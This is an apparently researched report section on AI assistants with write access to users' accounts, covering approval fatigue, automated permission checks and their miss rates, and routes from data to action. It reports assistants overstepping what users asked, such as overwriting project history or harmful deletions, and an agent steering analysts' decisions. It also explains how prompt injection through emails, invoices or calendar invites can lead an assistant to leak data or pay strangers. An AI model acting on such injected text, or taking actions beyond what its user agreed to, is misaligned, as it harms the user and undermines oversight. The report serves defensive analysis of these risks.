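The storage service could prevent this if the new tool needs a scope she has not granted, because it will refuse the call until she signs in again and agrees. PromptArmor recorded 86 new scopes that connectors requested during the study. But the tool needs no new scope if her first grant was already wide enough, and broad scopes make that common. If she had chosen "Allow read actions", ChatGPT would also ask her before the first deletion.

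PromptArmor writes that such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. It has a commercial reason to stress this, and some of its numbers sound worse than they are. The nine minutes in its title is the average time between changes of any kind, including edits to a description that may only correct a phrase. The 21 connectors that lost their read-only status are less than 1 per cent of those it tracked. PromptArmor monitored the connectors, not people's accounts, so it doesn't know how many users a new tool reached or whether the tool ran in any account without a request for approval.

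The study may understate the problem for two reasons. The two directories together listed only 1,442 connectors in early May, so many of the 2,517 must have joined partway through and had less time to change. The count of 21 also excludes connectors such as Dropbox's, which could already write a little and then became able to write much more. That kind of change matters at least as much for a user who has turned approval off, because she may have done so for the sake of one harmless tool.

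### What assistants do with the access

Hjarni's *What AI actually does with write access to your notes* counts the calls that assistants made to the online notebook Hjarni sells, which has its own MCP server. The count covers every completed call in the 30 days to August 25, 2026, except those from Hjarni's own test accounts. Of the 108,613 calls, from 558 people, 54 per cent read or searched notes and 24 per cent (26,510) created or changed a note. Assistants edited existing notes 3.7 times as often as they wrote new ones. ChatGPT made 85 per cent of the calls.

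That works out at about 48 writes per person in a month, though a few heavy users could account for much of it. The 24 per cent is a share of calls, while Stein's 65 per cent is a share of the tools that come with an installation, so the two figures do not conflict. An assistant that can write may still use most of its calls to read, as Hjarni's assistants did. If other connectors resemble this one, download figures greatly overstate how often assistants change things.

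It is uncertain whether users give assistants the same authority over email, calendars, databases and payments. Everyone in the sample chose a notebook made for assistants to use. Hjarni keeps every version of a note, so an owner can undo a bad edit with one click, and a clumsy note isn't sent to a client. The same people might be much stricter about email. The company treats the 26,000 writes as proof that people want an assistant to write in their notes, but its article ends with an invitation to sign up.

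Hjarni's log also cannot show whether anybody approved a write. The host handles approval before it sends the call to the server, so calls the user confirmed look the same on arrival as calls that ran without confirmation, and calls the user refused never arrive. Every connector vendor faces this limit, however good its records are. Only the company that runs the assistant can count approvals.

### How many people have connected an account

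Muse shows how quickly people can adopt an agent that depends on account access. Hindustan Times reported 2.5 million downloads soon after the September launch. The total had reached 10.9 million by Meta's earnings report on October 21, according to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited in The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. That day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). OpenAI's dots cannot have spread as far, because OpenAI still limited them to its higher-paying subscribers.

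Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of Muse's users engage with it on a given day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. He named shopping as the most common use, followed by personal productivity and connecting services such as email and calendars. That ranking does not show how many of the 10 million users have connected a mailbox. He also said that more than a quarter of users average purchases of over $200. If so, people already use Muse in a good deal of their spending, but the figure does not show whether they or Muse complete the purchases. KIOS's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) refers to surveys in which shoppers were growing more comfortable with agents but still preferred to handle the final purchase themselves.

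KIOS also describes a user whose agent had authority over some things and not others. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, gave Muse access to his inbox so that it could clear out old mail. Muse noticed that two shirts he had bought were now on sale and suggested asking for the difference. Lindsey contacted the shop himself, was refused, went back to Muse for better wording, and got $54.11. Muse had read his mail and given advice, but he later had it phone companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another. On those calls it acted in his name without using a mail connector. Meta's figure counts him as one account, the same as someone who installed Muse and never connected anything.

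The evidence on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install and run on their own machines, is weaker still. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that its GitHub page had passed 360,000 stars by May 2026, but a star is only a bookmark, and people can star software without installing it or install it without starring it. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied the registry from which OpenClaw users download skills, which are written instructions that tell the agent how to do a task. Among the skills they could read, 85 per cent showed signs of needing privileges such as running commands or using credentials. The most popular tenth of skills accounted for 47 per cent of downloads. They also found that the boom had passed its peak by June, so a count from the spring would be a poor guide to how many people still run the agent.

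Connectors looked rare in companies. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), from a security vendor, found that nearly half of employees had tried AI at work, but only 0.16 per cent of users, or about one in 600, worked with at least one connector. Those who did had 4.5 each on average, most often for business services such as SharePoint, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. The share could well be higher among people who work alone, because employees often need an administrator to enable a connector, while freelancers need nobody's permission.

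### What people say they allow

Stein, PromptArmor and Hjarni did not count approvals. Researchers can ask about approvals in surveys, but the answers depend on how people understand the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49 per cent used chatbots, with 24 per cent using them daily. In October the fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 US adults, and 68 per cent said they used an AI *agent* for a personal task at least once a week, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. That would mean more people use an agent every week than used any chatbot at all eight months earlier. The 10 million new Muse accounts are too few to explain the difference. Many of SEON's respondents probably had a chatbot or a voice assistant in mind.

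The survey question closest to standing authority comes from the consulting firm EY, whose *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits* (2026) covers more than 18,000 people in 23 countries. Sixteen per cent of respondents said that in the past six months they had used AI systems that act on their behalf without human intervention. Eleven per cent said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks in this way, and 10 per cent said an agent bought products for them.

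The 16 per cent figure covers more than people with an unsupervised assistant in their accounts. EY's examples include riding in a self-driving vehicle or taxi, which 9 per cent had done. A banking app that moves spare change into savings also acts without intervention, and a respondent could reasonably call it AI. If EY's four listed uses all fall within the 16 per cent, people in that group named between two and three uses each on average. They may be early adopters, or some of them may have ticked any use that sounded familiar.

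Other surveys asked what people would allow. *Meta și OpenAI vor ca agenții AI să-ți gestioneze viața digitală*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a 2026 survey of 14,300 consumers for the technology company Thales. Only 13 per cent would let an AI helper read and answer their email using information from their account and calendar. Seven per cent would let it move money between bank accounts, and 34 per cent would let it cancel subscriptions they no longer used. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes another survey, in which one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval.

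The share of EY's respondents who say they already let AI do their banking is larger than the share of Thales's who would let it transfer money. The samples and questions differ, so both figures could be right, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on either. The order of people's preferences seems more reliable. Thales's respondents were more willing to let AI manage their subscriptions than their email, and their email than their money. In SEON's survey, 34 per cent would share their calendar with an agent and 15 per cent their financial information. Both companies sell security products and benefit from public wariness, but that would not obviously produce the same order. An assistant that can pay without asking, like the designer's, is probably much rarer than one that can reorganise a calendar.

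The caution people express in surveys is also a poor guide to what they do once they have the product. Someone who says she would never let an assistant answer her email may press "Always allow" three weeks later, after seeing her fortieth approval request. She may also have a setting she never chose, such as Claude's Auto mode.

The closest substitutes for direct evidence about approvals come from people who build software. Stein cites a survey of practitioners who deploy agents, in which 68 per cent restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An assistant can search a mailbox and send several replies in ten steps, so even a restricted agent may act without approval of each action. Anthropic has published approval data for Claude Code, but programmers' habits are only a rough proxy for the designer's. A programmer can usually inspect and undo a change to code,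 whereas the designer cannot take back an email to a client.

Automation platforms such as Zapier, Make or n8n could produce the count more easily than anyone else, because they could search their stored workflows for ones with a write action and no approval step, without asking users. Counting their customers or supported apps would not answer the question, because it would not separate these workflows from ones that only send their owner a reminder.

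### What an estimate would need

A real estimate needs four shares, each taken among the people who remain after the one before it:

1. the share of assistant users who have connected an account;
2. among those, the share for whom a write action is available;
3. among those, the share with no approval step before that action;
4. among those, the share with a trigger that can start the assistant.

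Multiplying the first three gives the share of users whose assistant has standing authority. Multiplying that by the fourth gives the share whose assistant can also use this authority without a new request, as the designer's can. The table lists the nearest available figure for each.

| Share needed | Nearest figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Have connected an account | 0.16 per cent (LayerX) | Users in companies |
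| Write action available | 46 per cent for ChatGPT, 55 per cent for Claude (PromptArmor) | Connectors in a directory, June 2026 |
| No approval step | 16 per cent (EY) | People who say AI has acted for them without intervention, including by driving them |
| Have a trigger | Over 10 million accounts (Veiga) | People who have set up Muse and could give it a trigger |

Multiplying these figures would produce a number without much meaning. Pew's 49 per cent of US adults who use chatbots, multiplied by LayerX's 0.16 per cent and PromptArmor's 46 per cent for ChatGPT, gives about one adult in 2,800 who has connected an assistant that has write access, before considering approval. But 10 million Muse accounts amount to roughly one person in 40 in the United States and Canada. If only a tenth of those people let Muse change anything in an account, that is one in 400, or seven times as many, from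 a single product. LayerX's percentage describes people at work and is a very poor estimate for people at home.

The second row has a different fault, because it counts connectors when the chain should count people. Suppose a user switches on four ChatGPT connectors picked at random. Each has a 54 per cent chance of being unable to write, so the chance that none of the four can write is 0.54 to the fourth power, or about 9 per cent. About 91 per cent of such users would therefore have at least one write action available. In practice, users favour the popular connectors, which are more likely than average to be able to write, and this pushes the share higher. Some users will have turned the writing tools off, which pushes it lower.

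Even good figures for the whole user base can't safely be multiplied together, because the same people may be behind all of them. If 40 per cent of a product's users have connected an account and 40 per cent have turned approval off, multiplying them gives 16 per cent who have done both. The true share could be 40 per cent if they are the same people, or zero if everyone who connected an account left approval on. Enthusiasts who connect many accounts probably also find approval cards the most tiresome, so multiplying would tend to give too low a figure. Each share in the chain therefore has to be measured only among the users who remain after the previous step.

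The data also end at different times, Stein's in February 2026, PromptArmor's in June and Hjarni's in August. Claude gained the ability to send mail in August, Muse launched in September, and Anthropic began extending Auto mode as a default in late October. That last change alone could have shifted the third share substantially within weeks without any decision by users.

One vendor could avoid all these problems by using its own records. It would check every account on a single day and count those with a live access grant, an enabled tool for sending mail, no approval required for that tool, and an active trigger. It would then have to repeat the count for calendars, files and payments.

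## Why do users drop the approval step, and how much did it protect them?

One user has ChatGPT maintain a backlog of software tasks in Notion, an online workspace. ChatGPT asks for confirmation whenever it updates a task's status or time estimate, and the user always agrees. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, the user complained that the requests make the work "unnecessarily slow" and asked for a trusted setting.

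The user didn't want to give up approval altogether. The post suggests a lasting permission for one specific action, for chosen Notion pages, or for bulk edits over the next 30 minutes, while still requiring confirmation for destructive actions. It distinguishes updating a page from creating one, deleting data, sharing it with outsiders or paying for something. ChatGPT's permission settings are coarser than that, so a user like this has to keep approving requests or choose a setting that allows more than they need.

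Other users drop the approval step because they won't be there to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and shell command, so a programmer could not start a large task and walk away. The freelance designer has the same problem at night. If her assistant must ask before replying to a client, the client waits until she wakes up.

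### What programmers do with the requests

The best data on approval come from Claude Code. Many of its approval requests are for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can run a program, delete a folder or send a file to another computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its developer interface. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

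Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude. A beginner who approves each action beforehand rarely has a reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who last for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than the average beginner from the start.

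Interrupting an assistant works only while somebody is watching it, so nobody would stop the designer's assistant from sending a wrong email at three in the morning.

By August, Anthropic had more detailed figures, which it published to explain why it was making Auto mode the default in Claude Code. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Sixty-two per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python. Such a rule is broader than it may look, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

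Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 requests in a hundred if 97 were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most probably were. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier rate of 93 per cent. The share of refusals may have fallen because users are more fatigued, or because better models make fewer requests worth refusing.

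Anthropic also makes a comparison with plans, which users reject 39 per cent of the time when Claude presents them for approval before starting work. This is good evidence that users read at least some of what Claude shows them. But a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who declines a plan stays in planning and tells Claude what to change. Many of these rejections may therefore be edits, and editing a plan is different from spotting a command that would wipe a folder.

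### One dangerous command per session

To measure how well people spot such commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

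The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check in Auto mode blocked 937 (89.0 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. That leaves 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that both allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
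| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, and let 110 through. Adding a person would have raised detection by about half a percentage point compared with the check alone.

The testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2 per cent (six of 116) of those it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps whatever led the check to allow these commands also made them look harmless to people.

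It also matters whether the check can block a command or only warn the user. If the check had only flagged the 937 suspicious commands to the testers, and they had clicked as they did in the study, 800 would have run. A clear warning would presumably have made more of them refuse, but the study did not test one. In Claude Code, the check itself blocks the command. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

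Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the position of the planted command. If it didn't, the testers with long sessions may simply have been more careless. Even early on, testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so most of the misses had some cause other than fatigue, such as not reading the request, not understanding it, or not caring what happened to a test environment.

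A high detection rate is useful only if the check also lets harmless actions through. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

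Anthropic concluded from that evaluation that Auto mode is a clear improvement for people who skip the requests, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. The August experiment suggests that few of the testers reviewed actions that carefully, but it provides little evidence about people who do.

Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in Auto mode.

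These users had something to lose, so the objection that the test was artificial does not apply to their results. However, users chose their own mode and may have done riskier work in one than in the other. Flagged sessions are also an unusual sample, and if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to how often harm occurs in all sessions. The result agrees with the experiment, but on its own it would be weak evidence that the check caused the difference.

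### Would the designer do better with her own email?

Anthropic says its data are specific to Claude Code. It also paid for the experiment, did not name the vendor, and sells the product that the result favours. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use Auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. None of this makes the counts wrong, but an independent group should repeat the study before anyone treats the 13.6 per cent figure as true of people in general.

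The designer would probably do better than 13.6 per cent on her own correspondence. She only has to remember the client and her week to judge "Thursday at three suits me", while a tester judging a shell command had to know what it would do to somebody else's project. A mistake would also harm her rather than a research vendor.

The user's advantage over the check is greatest when the error lies in facts that the check doesn't have access to. In the design that Anthropic described, the check reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not what the tools return. This prevents hostile text in an email or web page from influencing the check directly, but it also means the check can't verify that Claude is using the right identifier.

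In the request about Thursday, for example, the call identified the message only by a number, so a check built this way couldn't tell whether the reply would go to the customer or the print shop. The designer could tell if the approval card showed her the recipient's name. For email, human review might therefore add much more than half a percentage point to the check, because the reviewer and the check would make different mistakes. This is a guess, since Anthropic has published no comparable test for email.

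Some dangerous emails would still get past her. A polite message with the correct date can have one wrong letter in the address, or an attachment that lists another client's rates. She would catch these only if the card showed the full address and the file, and she checked both.

She would also see far fewer requests than a programmer. People who let assistants write in Hjarni's online notebook averaged about 48 of these writes each in a month. At that pace, someone who approved every write would need a month to see as many requests as some testers saw in one session. The Notion user, with a stream of small updates, would see a number closer to a programmer's.

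Another difference is whether a mistake can be undone. In the same design, edits to files inside a programmer's project skip the check because the programmer can review and reverse them later. Enquiries that an assistant files in a table may be nearly as easy to review and reverse if the table keeps old versions, but the designer's sent mail and payments are not.

### Should approval go, or should it change?

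Anthropic's argument for removing routine approval requests relies on the fact that annoyed users bypass them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with the requests bypassed, and for those users even an imperfect automated check is a gain. The check would need to be very good if it were replacing an attentive person. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also advised policymakers in February against requiring human approval of every agent action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

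The programmer Simon Willison accepts much of this. He wrote in August that confirmation fatigue is real and that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that the check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. For the designer, this would mean taking the payment tool away from an assistant that reads strangers' mail, so that neither she nor a check has to catch a bad payment.

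The argument for keeping some approval is that the experiment tested only frequent, technically worded requests about commands that were nearly always safe. The designer might be more careful with a question that came twice a week and read "Pay £640 to this account?" Besides preventing disasters, approval lets her correct the price or soften the tone of a reply before it goes out. An email draft is therefore more like a plan, which users often send back, than a shell command.

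People who rely on Auto mode make this distinction themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai, who uses the mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to "click approve all the time". When Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he switches back and reads each review himself. He keeps the approval step only where mistakes would reach colleagues. By that standard, the designer would approve almost everything the assistant sends, because almost all of it goes to a client.

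Asking for approval less often won't be enough by itself, because testers in the experiment who had seen few requests still refused only about one dangerous command in six. The request must also tell people what they need to know, which is hard to design because an explanation can persuade as well as inform.

In the randomised trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst made four decisions about method. For each decision, the researchers had the agent favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random, and argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

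Even among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60 per cent switched when an AI agent argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Afterwards, 52 per cent of those who answered a questionnaire thought that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

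The trial shows how an agent's reasons can determine a choice that a person believes she is making herself. It doesn't show that analysts would have approved something harmful, because both options were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake. If an approval card says "The client has asked for an urgent refund, so I have prepared the payment", the designer may judge the explanation when she should be checking the account number. To avoid this problem, Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations before its automated check evaluates an action, and it found that the check did worse when they were included. A card for people could likewise show the recipient, the amount and the exact text, taken from the tool call and the connected account, before any reasons from the model.

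Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes a product that comes close to this. Anthropic released Claude Duet, its personal agent, in October as a research preview with a waitlist. Duet can use more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps*. It asks before it sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information. Its approval card shows the proposed action, the destination and the content, including recipients. A separate automated check assesses whether the action matches what the user wanted. The user must approve each payment separately, even in background routines.

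Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason to limit these requests, since too many "teach people to tap through them". It has published no figures on how well Duet's users judge the cards, so the design is plausible but unproven. Still, Anthropic has the strongest published evidence against routine approval, and it has kept approval for payments and deletions in Duet, the product that most resembles the designer's assistant. This fits the principle in its *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* that people should keep control before high-stakes decisions, such as cancelling a company's software subscriptions.

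The evidence supports dropping approval for frequent changes that are easy to undo, including most of the Notion user's updates, but not for payments or email to other people. Those requests are fewer, the user has more information about them than the check does, and nobody has measured how well she would review them.

### Automated checks become the default

Anthropic moved from approval requests to automated checks in stages. On March 24, 2026, it introduced Auto mode as a research preview for Claude Code on the Team plan, and it then recommended using the mode in isolated environments. All Claude Code users had access by July 10. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in Auto mode on every plan. The exception is organisations that use the configuration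 for HIPAA, the US law on health data, whose sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Anthropic warns users in its documentation not to treat Auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

Anthropic announced on October 22 that the extension to most Claude apps would come the following week, but it is unclear whether this happened on schedule. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations, but doesn't appear to have confirmed which apps now start in Auto mode. There is better evidence that the mode covers connector actions. In Claude Code, calls to outside tools go through the check unless a user's rule has already allowed them. The exception for Auto mode in Anthropic's Gmail instructions suggests that the check can also replace the user's approval of an email. Anthropic has not documented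 whether every connector works the same way.

Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen Auto mode in all its products, but the published results concern programming. The new default also applies to people who write to clients and manage calendars, though it is based on an experiment with shell commands. Apps that a user has connected to Claude carry over to Duet, so the same mailbox is subject to different rules in each. If the designer asks Duet to send a client a message that it considers sensitive, Duet shows her a card with the recipient and the text. If she asks Claude in Auto mode, it can send the message without asking her unless the check flags it.

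## How do separate connections add up to powers nobody chose?

An approval card or an automated check deals with one action at a time. Whether that action is sensible often depends on where the assistant got its information, and each new connection adds to what the assistant can read or do. The freelance designer's assistant can read her inbox, calendar and customer table. It can send mail, change the calendar, change the table and make payments. The model can use information from any source in any action, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 routes from information to action. The table gives a plausible use for each route.

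| Source | Send mail | Change the calendar | Change the table | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Answer an enquiry | Book the meeting a client asked for | Add a new customer | Pay an emailed invoice |
| Calendar | Remind a client about tomorrow | Move a clashing appointment | Record hours worked | Pay for a room she has booked |
| Customer table | Chase an unpaid invoice | Schedule a follow-up call | Merge duplicate entries | Refund a customer who paid twice |

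Only three of these routes begin and end in the same service. With the mail connector alone, the assistant could answer an enquiry but couldn't chase an unpaid invoice, because the list of unpaid invoices is in the table. The payment connection has no source of its own here, so without the others the assistant would pay only what the designer typed into the chat. The other nine exist because she attached all four services to one assistant, and none of them appeared on a sign-in screen.

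If she adds file storage that the assistant can both read and change, there are four sources and five actions, so the number of routes rises to 4 × 5 = 20. The fifth connection adds eight routes: four from her files to the old actions, three from the old sources to her files, and one within the storage itself. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes Jesse Levey, a father in the San Francisco Bay Area who tried to have Muse manage his three children's activities. He guessed that it would need access to "maybe like 65 different apps", but he gave up long before connecting that many. An assistant that could read and change all 65 would have 65 × 65 = 4,225 routes.

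These figures count all possible routes, including harmless ones. Most of the twelve are why the designer wanted an assistant, and ordinary errands need several services at once. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* covers a talk in which Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, gave the example of booking a concert for a group of friends. The agent would need the user's browser, card details, calendar and messages. Whittaker objected that this joins services that used to be separate and muddies their data, but a user who wants the agent to book the concert has to accept some of that joining.

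The count is also too low for two reasons. First, an assistant can combine sources, as it did when it used both the inbox and the calendar to answer the client about Thursday. Three sources can be used alone or together in seven ways, and with four actions that makes 28 routes. Second, the result of one route can become the source for another. A stranger's email might lead the assistant to write a new bank account number into the customer table. When the assistant reads the table a month later to issue a refund, nothing in the row shows that the number came from a stranger, so it looks like the designer's own record.

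But a single setting can close several routes. If the designer removes the payment tool, three of the twelve routes disappear. If she keeps it, those three remain, but she can require her approval before any payment goes through.

### How many routes are dangerous?

Researchers studied a simpler version of this question before chat assistants had connectors. On IFTTT, a user links one trigger to one action in a rule, first called a recipe and later an applet. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, examined 19,323 unique recipes. They sorted triggers and actions by who could see the information and who could influence it, and looked for recipes that moved information in an unsafe direction.

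A recipe can fail this test in two ways. In a secrecy violation, information reaches people who could not see it before, for example when a rule copies private photos to a public page. In an integrity violation, a less trusted source changes something the user trusts more. In the researchers' example, a rule sets each new photo from a section of Reddit as the user's phone wallpaper, so whoever posts there chooses what appears on the phone. Surbatovich and colleagues classed 49.9 per cent of the recipes, or roughly 9,600, as potentially unsafe.

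The wallpaper example shows why "potentially" matters, because a stranger can change the phone but the likely result is only unwanted wallpaper. The study also examined recipes but not the people who used them. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb and colleagues (2020) collected 732 applets that 28 participants had installed and asked the participants about them. They found that significantly fewer applets than earlier work suggested posed a realistic secrecy or integrity risk to the people who had installed them. For example, a rule that copies photos to a shared folder leaks nothing if the user has shared the folder only with herself.

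The 28 participants were generally unconcerned about possible harms, even after the researchers explained them. This fits the finding of low risk but supports it only weakly, because people can misjudge danger and the sample was small. The researchers also found new types of privacy risk in the applets, which the earlier method was not designed to detect because it focused on secrecy and integrity.

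The two studies together are a good reason not to treat the designer's twelve routes as twelve dangers. About half of the published recipes could in principle do harm, but far fewer realistically did once researchers looked at the users. A count of possible routes in an assistant probably exaggerates the danger too. The comparison is limited, though, because a recipe's author has fixed both ends of the route.

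### What changes when a model picks the action

Participants in the 2020 study had about 26 applets each, and each applet was one route that somebody had picked. The designer would have 20 routes after adding her file storage and 30 after adding one more service of the same kind, without having picked any of them. An IFTTT user can close a worrying route by deleting its rule, but the designer has no such rules, so she can close a route only by giving up a source or an action, along with the useful routes that share it.

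A fixed rule also limits what an outsider can do. The people posting on Reddit choose the picture, but they can't make the wallpaper rule send a text message. When a model picks the next action, it bases that choice partly on the outsider's text. Even an honest email that says "please move our meeting and refund the deposit" may lead to a calendar change and a payment, although the designer built no rule connecting her inbox to either one.

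An assistant is harder to check in advance than a recipe. Surbatovich and colleagues could classify a recipe by reading it, because it does the same thing on every run. An assistant's route through the designer's accounts depends on the wording of each message and on the model, which may respond differently to the same wording on another day. A researcher could list the designer's tools and draw the table of twelve, but couldn't tell from it which routes the assistant will use next week.

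The model's judgement can also help. A rule that posts every new photo will post a photo of a passport, while a capable model might recognise the passport and stop. An assistant could well be safer than a badly chosen rule when the risk is an honest mistake in ordinary data. But the same flexibility lets text written by someone else change what the assistant does.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

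The best-known account of which combinations are dangerous comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The programmer, who coined the term "prompt injection", named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
3. a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

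A language model receives the user's request, the contents of an email and the results of a search as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should take instructions from. It may therefore follow an instruction in an email as if the user had typed it. Developers can make this less likely, but nobody has a method that prevents it completely. Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through.

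The designer's setup has all three capabilities several times over. Her rates and unpaid invoices are private. Anyone can email her, and in many calendars anyone can send an invitation, so two of her three sources may contain a stranger's text. Sent mail and calendar invitations can both carry information out. A mail connector that can read and send has all three capabilities by itself, because an inbox holds both private messages and messages from strangers. Other attacks cross from one service to another. Privacy International mentions a security researcher who showed that a malicious calendar invitation could lead an assistant connected to both Google Calendar and Gmail to disclose emails.

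Willison lists 14 products in which researchers found this kind of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Claude's iPhone app. He adds three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the product. They could do this because they controlled the whole product. When users mix tools from different suppliers, Willison writes, "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you", and he advises avoiding the combination.

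The company that runs the assistant can see every tool the user has attached and can require approval for some of them. The makers of the individual tools don't have that view. For example, the maker of a mail server can't know that the same assistant is also connected to a customer table, because MCP deliberately isolates servers from one another.

Following the advice to avoid the combination also means giving up more in 2026 than it did in June 2025. Willison wrote mainly for people who were attaching MCP tools themselves, when assembling all three capabilities took some effort. A personal agent with a mailbox and a browser has all three as soon as the user signs in, so someone who follows the advice strictly can hardly use such an agent.

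Willison's test covers data theft, so it can miss other losses. Suppose the designer disconnected her calendar and customer table, kept an empty mailbox for invoices, and had her assistant pay whatever arrived there. The assistant would have access to almost no private data, but a stranger could still take her money by sending a convincing invoice. In the terms of the IFTTT research, Willison describes a secrecy violation caused by an attacker, while the false invoice is an integrity violation.

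### The confused deputy with four accounts

Norm Hardy's older confused deputy problem covers both kinds of loss. In his example, a user gave a compiler the name of a file that held billing records, and the compiler, which had permission to write to that file, overwrote it.

The designer's assistant has permissions for four accounts, and anyone who can write to her can supply the names it acts on. For example, a stranger emails her an invoice that names a bank account. The stranger has no permission to spend the designer's money, but the assistant does. It reads the account number as text and puts it in a new payment call, which it sends to the payment service with the designer's own credential.

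Hardy proposed that a program refer to a file only through a capability, a kind of key that both identifies the file and permits its use. Under this scheme, the compiler's user would have had to supply a key to the billing file. The user had none, so the compiler could not have written there on the user's behalf. Similarly, a stranger's invoice would arrive without a key to the designer's money, and the assistant could pay it only if she added one. Email carries no such keys, so the assistant uses its own permissions to act on a message, whether it comes from a client or a thief.

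Extra connections give the deputy more power but no better information. Hardy's compiler could damage one directory, but an assistant can take a name from any of its sources and use it in any of its accounts. Each of the designer's twelve routes is therefore a place where the assistant can act on a stranger's words using her permissions.

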